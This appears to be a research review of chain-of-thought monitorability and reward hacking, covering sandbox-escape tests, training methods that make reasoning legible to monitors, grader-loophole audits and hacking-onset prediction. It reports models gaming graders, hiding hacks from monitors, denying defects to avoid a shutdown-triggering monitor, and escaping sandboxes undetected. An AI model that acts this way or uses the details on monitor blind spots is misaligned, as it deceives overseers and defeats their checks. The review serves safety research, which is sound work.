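The most alarming result comes from AISI's test of whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. Monitors caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

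This monitor read only the model's actions, so the result is no evidence that the reasoning has become less informative, and grading the reasoning is unlikely to have caused the result. Other tests of actions suggest the opposite trend, since OpenAI found that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessors.

### How much of the change comes from penalties?

Very little of the measured decline can be traced to penalties. The largest recorded change is Astra's jump in no-reasoning capability, and penalising what a model writes is unlikely to teach it to solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its reasoning. Better base models and new architectures are more plausible causes. The jump in controllability also occurred in a model whose reasoning, according to OpenAI, was under no direct pressure. If that is right, a model can gain a great deal of control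 over its reasoning without anyone grading that reasoning.

Anthropic's models provide weak evidence that grading has an effect. Earlier Claude models had much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and *astra is hard to monitor* raises accidental grading as a possible reason. Mythos Preview also had more control than the later Mythos 5.1 on one of two test prompts. This would be consistent with grading increasing control, because Mythos Preview's exposure to grading was higher than Anthropic's minimum estimate for Mythos 5. But these models differ in many other ways, the later models' exposure may have been higher than that minimum, and Astra has since caught up with Claude.

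Controllability and no-reasoning capability are poor tests for the damage that penalties are most likely to cause, because both measure what a model can do. Redwood Research expects grading to have little effect on what a model can do silently, and to change mainly whether it writes something down when it doesn't need to. A penalty could therefore make a model less likely to volunteer information in its reasoning without changing either measure, so stable results would not show that penalties are harmless.

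Measuring this damage requires training two models that differ only in the penalty, then comparing how openly they reason about the same misbehaviour. In the nearest published example, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect from accidental grading. Neither company has published such a comparison for the penalties it deliberately applies to outputs. These penalties affect far more of the training than the accidents did, and their effect on monitorability is unknown.

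## Can training make reasoning more informative to a monitor?

Training can make reasoning less useful to a monitor without anyone intending it, so researchers have also tried training in the other direction. Four approaches have published results:

| Approach | What it does | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reward description training | Tells the model in the prompt what the reward favours | A complete earlier training run with its rewards |
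| Mutual-information training | Rewards reasoning that helps to predict the output | Nothing about the hack |
| Disclosure reward | Rewards reasoning that admits what influenced the answer | The influence and the behaviour it should cause |
| Expert traces or extra scores | Gives examples of good reasoning, or adds a reasoning score to the reward | A stronger model that can solve the task, or the means to compute the score |

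### Putting the reward into the prompt

The hacking models in Yan and Hewitt's experiments reasoned about whatever the prompt told them, which was the intended task. Reward description training adds what the prompt left out:

1. Train the model as usual. Every 10 steps, sample outputs for 50 set-aside prompts and record their rewards.
2. Take the five prompts whose rewards varied most and show their outputs and rewards to another language model, which proposes eight short descriptions of what the reward favours.
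3. Put each description into the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train the original model again from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of each group. Compute every update as if the description had not been there.

Because of the last step, the model learns to write the same open reasoning when it gets an ordinary prompt.

Only half of the group gets the description because GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Suppose four of eight rollouts on the length task get the description, plan a long answer and exceed the limit, while the other four plan a short answer and stay within the limit. The average reward is 0.5, so the four that openly plan a long answer get an advantage of +0.5 and the other four get −0.5. If all eight had the description and wrote long answers, every advantage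 would be zero.

The descriptions identified the hacks well. One said that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". After training, the reasoning on the coding task included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor flagged 85% of hacks on average, up from 18%. These are the averages over three models:

| Task | Hack rate, before → after | Corrected score, before → after | Plain score, before → after |
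|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judge | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The method mostly exposes hacks without preventing them. Most of the fall in the hack rate came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where its rate fell from 100% to 45%.

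The two scores disagree on the coding task because the models sometimes wrote code that failed every test. The misspecified reward requires a program to pass at least one test and fail at least one, but the published descriptions mention only the failing, so a model could follow them and still fail every test. Such code doesn't count as a hack, so a monitor that had correctly read the model's plan lost points. Yan and Hewitt treat this as an artefact of the labels, which seems right.

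The false alarms on correctly trained models are a drawback, and they were worst on the judge task. If the monitor flagged 85% of hacks on average over all nine combinations of model and task, it must have flagged at least 55% on the judge task, even if it caught every hack elsewhere. A plain score of 0.27 then means it cleared at most about half of the honest rollouts. These false alarms are partly understandable, because the description for these models included advice to score the responses as a tie regardless of quality, and reasoning that follows this advice doesn't sound like fair judging.

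Some descriptions of the correct reward were wrong. According to two of the three descriptions for the coding task, the grader might reject valid but unconventional code, but the grader only ran tests. Training on such a description could teach a model to state a motive that did not come from its reward.

A developer who learns that the reward favours Gemini could also fix the reward. The first three steps are therefore useful by themselves for auditing a reward, and retraining makes most sense when the reward is hard to fix.

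### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the reasoning $c$ helps to predict the output $o$ for someone who already has the prompt $q$:

$$I(o; c \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid q, c)}{\pi(o \mid q)}\right]$$

If a model writes "Output code" before every program, its reasoning says nothing about which program will follow, and the mutual information is zero.

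Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn this quantity into a reward. GRPO already samples a group of $n$ rollouts per prompt, so they compare how likely each output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning in the group:

$$r_i^{\text{MI}} = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid q, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid q, c_k)\right]$$

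Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose one rollout on the leap-year task plans and submits a lookup list, and another works out and submits the full rule. If the lookup list has a probability of 0.8 after its own rollout's reasoning and 0.2 after the other's, the average is 0.5. Before dividing by length, the list's reward is log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If both reasoning traces contained only "Output code", the list would be equally likely after either, and the reward would be zero.

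Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor to predict a property of the output only if this mutual information is above zero. But that isn't enough. If $y$ is the property of interest, such as whether the program is a hack, then

$$I(o; c \mid q) = I(y; c \mid q) + I(o; c \mid y, q)$$

Only the first term, $I(y;c \mid q)$, helps the monitor. Reasoning that reveals a program's variable names adds to the second term. The first term also limits how much the monitor can gain. Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(y;c \mid q)}$. If the reasoning adds 0.02 units of information about $y$, the limit is 20 percentage points.

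The formula gives no reward for admitting a hack that the model submits in every rollout for a prompt, because all the traces then predict that hack equally well. It also gives no reward for a remark that has no bearing on the output, such as a stray mention of wanting power.

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward under hostile conditions by rewarding small Qwen models both for passing a flawed check and for convincing a monitor that they weren't hacking. In one environment, the model saw two of three unit tests and could hard-code the answers. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean, but the grader checked only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement passed.

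Without the mutual-information reward, the models learned to hack while writing reasoning that looked genuine. With it, the coding model stopped hacking, the maths model never started, and the Lean model hacked less but did not stop. The monitor remained accurate in the coding and maths environments, about as accurate as when training used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict.

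### Repairing three damaged models

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, some of the same researchers use mutual information in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for correct answers and no monitor. One change is that the most informative quarter of traces in each group get the same reward, so training concentrates on the others. The other is a limit on how far the model can change the output it writes after a given prompt and reasoning. Without this limit, the model could develop a private code in which a harmless phrase comes to predict a particular hack.

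They began with a Qwen model that had learned to hard-code test answers and to hide this from a monitor:

| Training | Hack rate | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no limit on change | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

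With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%. Most of this drop came from less hacking rather than better detection, since undetected hacks would have fallen to 26% of programs even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks.

Rewarding informative reasoning also led the model to write correct code. The paper distinguishes revelation, where the model does the same thing but describes it more openly, from replacement, where it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. Most of the improvement here was replacement. The damaged model could already write correct code when the researchers gave it the repaired model's reasoning. Training had mainly made the model produce such reasoning more often.

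The next model handled customer support. Fine-tuning on invented documents had taught it to deny product defects, and other documents had described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the denials. It denied known defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After repair, it denied them in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to under 2%. Before fine-tuning, the model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases, so the repair was far from complete. Repair without the limit on change eliminated the denials, so the limit isn't always an advantage.

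The third model, gpt-oss-120b, gave less detail in its reasoning because training had rewarded shorter reasoning. Repair recovered 56% of its lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems it recovered only 24%. The original loss on the science questions was small, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well as the repair. Accuracy on these questions was 47% with the limit and fell to 27% without it.

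### Rewarding a model for disclosing an influence

Mutual-information training doesn't specify what the reasoning should reveal. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, specify it exactly. They wrote 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ only in an added piece of text: a missing fact, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to lie. Each pair has a target, which is the response that the added text should lead to. A judge model reads the answer and the reasoning separately, and the reward depends on both verdicts:

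| | Reasoning credits the added text and commits to the target | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match the target | −2 | 0 |

In a group with one rollout of each kind, the average reward is zero, so these numbers are also the advantages. An influenced answer gains six points if the model is open about the influence.

The table also rewards the model for being influenced by the added text. When that text is an incentive to lie, the target is the lie. A model that always lies and discloses the reason with probability $d$ earns $4d - 2(1-d) = 6d - 2$ on average, which is more than the 0 for ignoring the incentive whenever $d$ is above one third. Once the model has learned to disclose, it therefore earns more by lying and disclosing why than by being honest.

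It can also reward a model for falsely claiming to have used a suggestion. The suggested answers in the training data are always correct, so a model that solves an arithmetic problem by itself still gives an answer that matches the target. If it says it solved the problem by itself, it gets −2 because its reasoning doesn't credit the suggestion, whereas it would get +4 for crediting the suggestion.

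Fu and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them with three monitors on 12 tasks from MonitorBench, a public benchmark. They also tried two methods in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has private instructions to explain the influence. Their main score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. The disclosure reward raised it by 0.8 to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale.

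In one example, a VPN app advertises privacy while collecting user data. According to the prompt, leaving privacy out of the advertising would reduce downloads. The original model wrote in its reasoning that it rejected deception, but its answer still promoted privacy. After training, its answers were equally misleading, but its reasoning connected them to the pressure for downloads. Two of the three monitors never flagged the original reasoning in four attempts, whereas all three flagged the new reasoning every time.

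The same paper shows how uncertain such scores are. Some target answers would have occurred without the added text, and the ideal measure is the share of *caused* answers that the monitor catches. Call this share $r_c$. With $R$ as the correction defined earlier and TPR as the share of all target answers that the monitor flags,

$$\max\left(0, \frac{\text{TPR} + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1, \frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\right)$$

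The upper bound is the corrected true positive rate that Yan and Hewitt use. For a monitor that flags 18% of hacks with $R = 0.78$, it is 0.23. The lower bound is zero because all the flagged hacks might have happened anyway. The earlier range of 0.18 to 0.23 for this monitor assumes that none of them would have. If a monitor flags 85% of hacks with the same $R$, the range is 0.81 to 1, so the bounds are much more useful for a good monitor.

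Measured by the lower bound, 26 of the 27 combinations still improved. On one task, however, a model trained by self-distillation gained 12 points by the upper bound but lost 6 by the lower bound.

### Examples of good reasoning and rewards for using it

Yu and colleagues looked for a remedy on eight puzzles where outcome training had left reasoning that the model hardly used and that a reader could not follow to an answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but left out the final answers. They then trained on correct answers as usual:

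| Expert traces | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two examples were enough to prevent the collapse in sufficiency, and increasing the number from 64 to 512 made little difference to causal importance. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. The examples probably taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to explain itself. This makes them attractive, but the method requires a stronger model that can already solve the task honestly.

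Yu and colleagues also tried adding either score to the reward during reinforcement learning, a method that needs no expert. Rewarding either score raised both. The model learned more slowly at first, but its final accuracy was about the same. The extra reward didn't improve accuracy on tasks the model could almost never solve.

Both scores can rise without the reasoning becoming more informative. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but Yu and colleagues still found an improvement with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. They report no similar check for causal importance, which rises when the final answer becomes probable later in the reasoning. In the earlier four-token example, keeping the probability of the final answer at 0.1 until the last token would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.40, although the reasoning may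 contain no more information. The traces did gain concrete steps and calculations, which suggests that delay wasn't the main cause of the higher score. Their wording was less varied than after fine-tuning on expert traces.

### Is this the pressure that developers try to avoid?

Developers generally avoid basing rewards on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares it to a private space where a model can think without being punished for "thought crimes". All four approaches intrude on this space. Reward description training and expert traces influence the reasoning without scoring it, while the other two score it.

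Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't protect it completely, because habits learned from rewards on outputs can carry over to it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also describes how training can reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it makes a safe-looking output more likely. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning became misleading in their maths and Lean environments even when the reward depended only on the output. Developers deciding whether to grade reasoning are therefore comparing one kind of training pressure on it with another.

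A mutual-information reward favours openly stated hacks over silent ones. Suppose a group contains two lookup lists, one with an openly stated plan and one with only "Output code", and two correct programs whose reasoning states the full rule. The stated plan makes its lookup list easy to predict, so it earns a positive reward, while "Output code" could precede any of the programs and earns little or nothing. A penalty for stating the plan would instead favour the silent hack, as in the earlier example of a grader that reads the reasoning.

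This is a good reason to treat a reward for information differently from a penalty for bad content. The reason is weaker for the disclosure reward, because a judge reads the reasoning and the model can learn what the judge rewards. Mutual-information training uses no outside judge, but the model could still write text that raises the estimate without helping a monitor.

Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling gpt-oss-120b about the reward. When the prompt explained the formula and how to exploit it, a judge found deliberate gaming in 1.1% of rollouts. A vaguer prompt said only that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. With that prompt, the model repeated its answer at least twice in 55% of traces, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. The estimated mutual information rose from 0.051 to 0.064. Anwar and colleagues consider the difference unimportant, but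 an increase of about 25% is hard to dismiss, especially as the reasoning's coverage fell slightly.

Rewarding a model for writing readable reasoning could also teach it to control what it reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested this on science questions by asking the models to follow instructions about their reasoning. Adjusted for length, the compressed model's compliance rate was 6.1% before repair and 6.0 to 7.0% afterwards. That is reassuring, but the instructions concerned the form of the reasoning, and a model trying to hide something might behave differently.

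### How much of the gain comes from the metric?

For the hard-coding model, mutual-information training didn't help the monitor just by giving it more reasoning to read. Rewarding length produced traces that were just as long, about 235 tokens on average, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks, compared with 37.4% after mutual-information training. Copied answers don't explain the gain either, since deleting them from the reasoning hardly changed the scores.

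Judges' ratings of the reasoning are less trustworthy. In Anwar and colleagues' maths environment, rewarding the model for fooling the monitor raised the coverage rating from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4, even though the monitor became less accurate. The judge presumably gave credit for detailed reasoning that wasn't how the model reached its answer. This weakens the results for the compressed model, which depend on the same kind of rating.

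Multiplying the true positive and true negative rates can also favour the wrong method. In the table for the hard-coding model, the version without a limit on change scores about 0.44 and the version with the limit scores 0.36. Yet the version with the limit writes more than twice as many correct programs and leads to a fifth as many false alarms. The product measures only detection, so it doesn't reflect how much programming ability the model lost in becoming easier to monitor.

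The model may also become easier to predict because its behaviour becomes more uniform. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* attributes much of the improvement under ordinary outcome training to narrower and more predictable reasoning. Something similar happened when *Monitorability Is Trainable* used mutual information, without a limit, to train a model on harmful requests. Unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 3.7%, and one monitor's F1 score for recognising safe responses (which combines how many it finds with how often it is right) rose from 63 to 94, but its score on the harder class fell from 48 to 31. With the limit, both scores rose, from 63 to 82 and from 48 to 52.

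False confessions, in which a model credits a suggestion it didn't use, are the most serious problem for the disclosure results. If a model credits every suggestion, the monitor flags more of the target answers, and both the upper and lower bounds rise. The scores subtract for false alarms only when the answer misses the target, so such a model could score well without helping the monitor identify which answers were influenced. Fu and colleagues say that better scores don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

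The hard-coding and customer-support models provide the best evidence of a real improvement. After repair, their reasoning influenced their outputs more and agreed with those outputs more often. For instance, the hard-coding model had often described a general solution and then submitted a list of expected answers, but after repair it more often described the program it wrote.

It isn't clear how long such improvements last. The effect of Yu and colleagues' expert traces persisted through later reinforcement learning, but those runs rewarded correct answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether a repaired model would stay monitorable through further training or if it tried to evade the monitor.

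## When must a loophole be closed before the reasoning can be relied on?

Developers can use a monitor to find loopholes during training, to supply a reward or penalty, or to assure people that the finished model is safe to use. They can start looking for loopholes right away, even with a poor monitor. The other two uses depend on the monitor catching most of the remaining hacks, which becomes less likely once training has rewarded a loophole.

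### What each use needs from the monitor

In a search for loopholes, one correct flag can be enough to reveal a flaw in the grader. Suppose a monitor catches 18% of hacks, the average in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, and its misses are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of 15 hacks is 1 − 0.82¹⁵, or about 95%. A monitor that catches 1% would need about 300 hacks for the same chance, and someone would have to pick out the few correct flags from many false alarms. A search fails completely only if the monitor misses every hack of a particular kind.

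When a monitor's verdicts determine the reward or penalty, its wrong verdicts affect training too. As the four-rollout example showed, penalising a caught hack raises the advantage of a missed one. While the loophole stays open, the penalty can therefore train the model towards hacks the monitor can't detect.

Assurance is harder still, because it rests on the monitor finding nothing. If a monitor flags none of $n$ randomly chosen rollouts, the true share of flagged rollouts is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The monitor sees only a fraction of the hacks, so the upper limit on the hack rate $h$ is

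$$h < \frac{3}{n \times \text{TPR}}$$

With 1,000 rollouts and a true positive rate of 0.85, the limit is 0.35%. It rises to 1.7% with a rate of 0.18 and to 30% with a rate of 0.01. The true positive rate should be the one for hacks that the finished model uses. If training has favoured hacks that leave no trace in the reasoning, a rate measured on earlier hacks will be too high, and the limit calculated from it will be too low.

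Closing the loophole late removes the reward for the hack but may not restore the reasoning. A model that has learned to write only "Output code" as its reasoning may continue after the repair if its honest programs pass just as often without more. Developers may then have to return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

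### Four conditions that make closing urgent

Developers should close the loophole before relying on the reasoning when the hack needs little written reasoning, when training often rewards the hack, when the detector misses many cases, or when the monitor's verdict is used to compute the reward.

Whether a model needs to reason in writing probably matters most. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI trained Olmo-3-32b, an open model, on coding problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them, but it learned to use them anyway. Across three random seeds, the model's reasoning was consistently less likely to match its cheating when training included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For Qwen-2.5-32b, which they trained once with the penalty and once without,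 the mismatch rate was close to 100% with it and about 70% without it.

No grader read the reasoning in these runs. The proposed explanation is that the KL penalty slightly discourages any talk of cheating, because the original model would have reasoned about solving the problem honestly. If the model has to plan the hack in writing, the plan earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. If it can hack without a plan, writing one earns no extra reward, and the penalty gradually removes it. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch rate. The experiments used few seeds and only three hacks, which worked on every problem, so the explanation needs further testing.

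A hack can make up a much larger share of rewarded rollouts than of all rollouts. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on office, terminal and coding tasks together. In one early run, the model copied leaked solutions in 12.33% of its rollouts in the CodeWorld coding environment. These made up 42.84% of the rollouts that earned any reward, because most honest attempts failed. A developer who looked only at the overall hack rate would have underestimated the hack's share of rewarded rollouts more than threefold.

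Missed hacks also make a low hack rate hard to interpret. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run in which a grader set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero before computing the advantages. The confirmed share stayed below 2% throughout. If the grader caught half of all hacks, the true share could have been nearly 4%, and if it caught only 18%, about 11%. The low confirmed share is good evidence that the hacks the grader could recognise didn't become common, but it doesn't rule out that others did.

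The last condition, that a verdict affects the reward, applies even when the reward encourages openness. UK AISI deducted 0.5 points for reasoning that didn't match the output, while a successful hack earned 4 points. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, but the model kept hacking. Models that hacked openly also misbehaved about three times as often on separate tests as those that hacked without saying so. UK AISI suggests that a model that spells out a hack may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. If this result holds up, training a model to be open about a hack while still rewarding the hack could make the model easier to monitor but worse behaved.

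### Hacks that need a written plan

Closing the loophole first matters less when a hack is hard enough that the model has to work it out in writing. The outcome reward then favours writing out the plan, which a monitor can check. METR found that the reasoning almost always included such plans when its models had to decode difficult clues. UK AISI cites a similar result from Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models had more difficulty evading a monitor when the exploit was hard enough to require reasoning. Developers can reasonably continue training while they repair this kind of loophole, provided the monitor's verdict is not used in the reward.

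This exception is narrower than it sounds, because a difficult programming problem can have a very easy hack. Difficulty also varies by model. UK AISI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits in several test environments without any written reasoning, and they almost always succeeded. These models would not usually hack there unprompted, so the test measured only their ability to do so. Developers can still usefully copy the test. If the current model can produce a hack with its reasoning switched off, they shouldn't count on its reasoning to reveal that hack later.

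### Can developers close loopholes that no one has found?

Developers can't close a loophole until someone finds it, and reading the model's reasoning is one of the best ways to find it, so the search should begin immediately. Developers don't have to wait for training to produce the hacks, because they can ask capable models to cheat.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to hack 1,860 tasks without seeing the graders' code. They succeeded in 409 (22%). They found exploits for 47 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. The audit recorded 3,632 successful attempts, almost nine per hackable task. Some tasks had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

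*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes another audit, which used one agent to look for hacks, another to repair the tasks and a third to solve them. It found that 323 of 1,968 tasks were hackable. The paper also cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct code changes and rejected incorrect ones. An automatic repair may therefore leave the loophole open or start rejecting correct solutions.

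Optimising a model's prompt could also expose loopholes with few resources. When Biddulph and Carroll optimised a prompt instead of the model's weights, the resulting prompt described the hacks in plain language. Developers could presumably do this before training and use the prompt as a list of loopholes to fix.

An audit before training won't find every loophole. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 of its code repositories during the run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. Closing the loophole first can therefore only mean closing the loopholes that an active search has found and fixing the rest before training has rewarded them much. Developers can partly predict how long they have to do this.

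### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack*, by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. The paper found that a model that hacks more often before training doesn't always reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all affect the onset.

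SimHack is a small simulator that leaves out the language model. For each training problem, it keeps only the probabilities of three kinds of rollout: correct, hacking and other. At each step it draws a batch of rollouts $B_t$ from these probabilities, then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ holds the current probabilities, and $\odot$ multiplies each by its own factor. The factors $\alpha$ strengthen or weaken what the model already does on a problem. The terms $\beta$ add behavior that is new to the problem, including habits learned on other problems. If the model never hacks a particular problem, multiplying by $\alpha$ leaves the share of hacks at zero. A $\beta$ of 0.02 for hacking raises that share to about 2%, which $\alpha$ can then amplify.

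The researchers fitted these quantities to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight different training set-ups, and compared the predictions with real runs:

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

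Five real runs did worse because the onset varies considerably between runs that differ only in their random seed. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model. The average slightly understates the error because it includes the set-up with a lower learning rate, where both methods have an error of exactly zero. Hacking probably never took over in that set-up, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is about 13%.

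The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. Four orders they designed with it delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier, even though easier problems were found to reduce hacking. An easy-first order leaves the hard problems for the end, when few honest solutions remain to compete with hacks.

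Developers can use SimHack to estimate how long they have to deal with a known loophole, but not to find a new one, because someone first has to label the hacks. For the loophole with visible example tests, a program counts as a hack only if it passes all the examples and none of the other tests. Even the leap-year lookup list might not count, because it answers "no" for every year it doesn't contain. That is right for most years, so the list would pass some of the other tests. The models also had their reasoning switched off, so the onset is when hacking becomes common. Another model's reasoning might stop being informative earlier or later than that.

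### Which flaws do models find first?

Graders other than tests can have loopholes too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that score answers against written criteria. Its testbed, CHERRL, gives such a judge one known flaw. An ordinary judge scores the answer, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature, such as self-praise. CHERRL records the two scores separately, so the researchers can see when the model being trained starts pursuing the bonus at the expense of quality.

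They distinguish how easily a model discovers a flaw, measured by when hacking begins, from how quickly it exploits the flaw afterwards. Discovery depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

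| Rewarded feature and task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Log-reading agent's estimate | Chain-of-thought monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, following instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Self-praise, health questions | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Special format, following instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words, health questions | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
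| Blessing phrases, health questions | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words, following instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |

Within each kind of task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that as good answers become more common, so do the features found in them, which makes the model more likely to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to settle this. In two further runs, the model never adopted the rewarded feature.

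How quickly the model exploited the bonus depended on how hard the feature was to produce. In five of the six runs, the feature spread rapidly within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the special format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

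Developers could use this distinction to decide what to repair first. They need to close a flaw that is easy to discover and exploit before training, because exploiting it may be the dominant behavior by the next audit. They have more time to close a flaw that depends on a format the model can barely produce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also addresses the problem of predicting, before training, how models will hack language-model judges.

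The log-reading agent in the table is a language model that searches the record of a training run. It has access to the prompts, answers, scores and scoring criteria, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, measures it and narrows down when the change began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and most of its total error came from the run with the special format. The chain-of-thought monitor, which judged each step's traces in isolation, missed the hacking in three runs, and giving it the scores didn't help.

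An agent like this might also catch the preference for Gemini in Yan and Hewitt's judge task. But all six runs in the test contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The agent also needs a visible change over time, so it will tend to find a hack after training has begun to reward it.

### Three repairs in one training run

In the Maco-RL run, developers first responded to a flawed grader with a mild penalty. In one group of tasks, Claw-Anything, the model had to handle email, calendars and documents by calling software tools. The reward came partly from a language-model judge, which was too lenient about calls the software couldn't read. At step 93, one rollout received the full reward of 1 although the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two steps later, every Claw-Anything rollout used in training contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of all turns.

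Zhang and colleagues tightened the grading, so that only successful calls counted towards completing the task, and went back to earlier checkpoints three times:

| Trouble by step | Restarted from step | New measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 70 | Subtract 0.1 per malformed call, but never go below zero | Renewed decline at step 146 |
| 146 | 130 | Halve the response budget to 64,000 tokens and cut the turns from 150 to 50 | Collapse at step 187 |
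| 187 | 170 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call | Stable until step 270, the end of the reported run |

Zhang and colleagues don't analyse why the 0.1 penalty failed, but the arithmetic suggests two reasons. The reward couldn't fall below zero, so malformed calls beyond the tenth didn't reduce it further. If all eight rollouts in a group had at least ten, they all received zero and there was no update. The penalty could also leave malformed calls with a positive advantage, because the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other seven. A rollout with three malformed calls and otherwise full marks keeps a reward of 0.7, so if the others average 0.3, every token gets an advantage of +0.4, including those in the malformed calls.

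Under the final rule, a rollout with a malformed call gets a reward of zero, the lowest possible, so its advantage can never be positive. The rule doesn't rely on the lenient grader's judgement, because the software detects the error.

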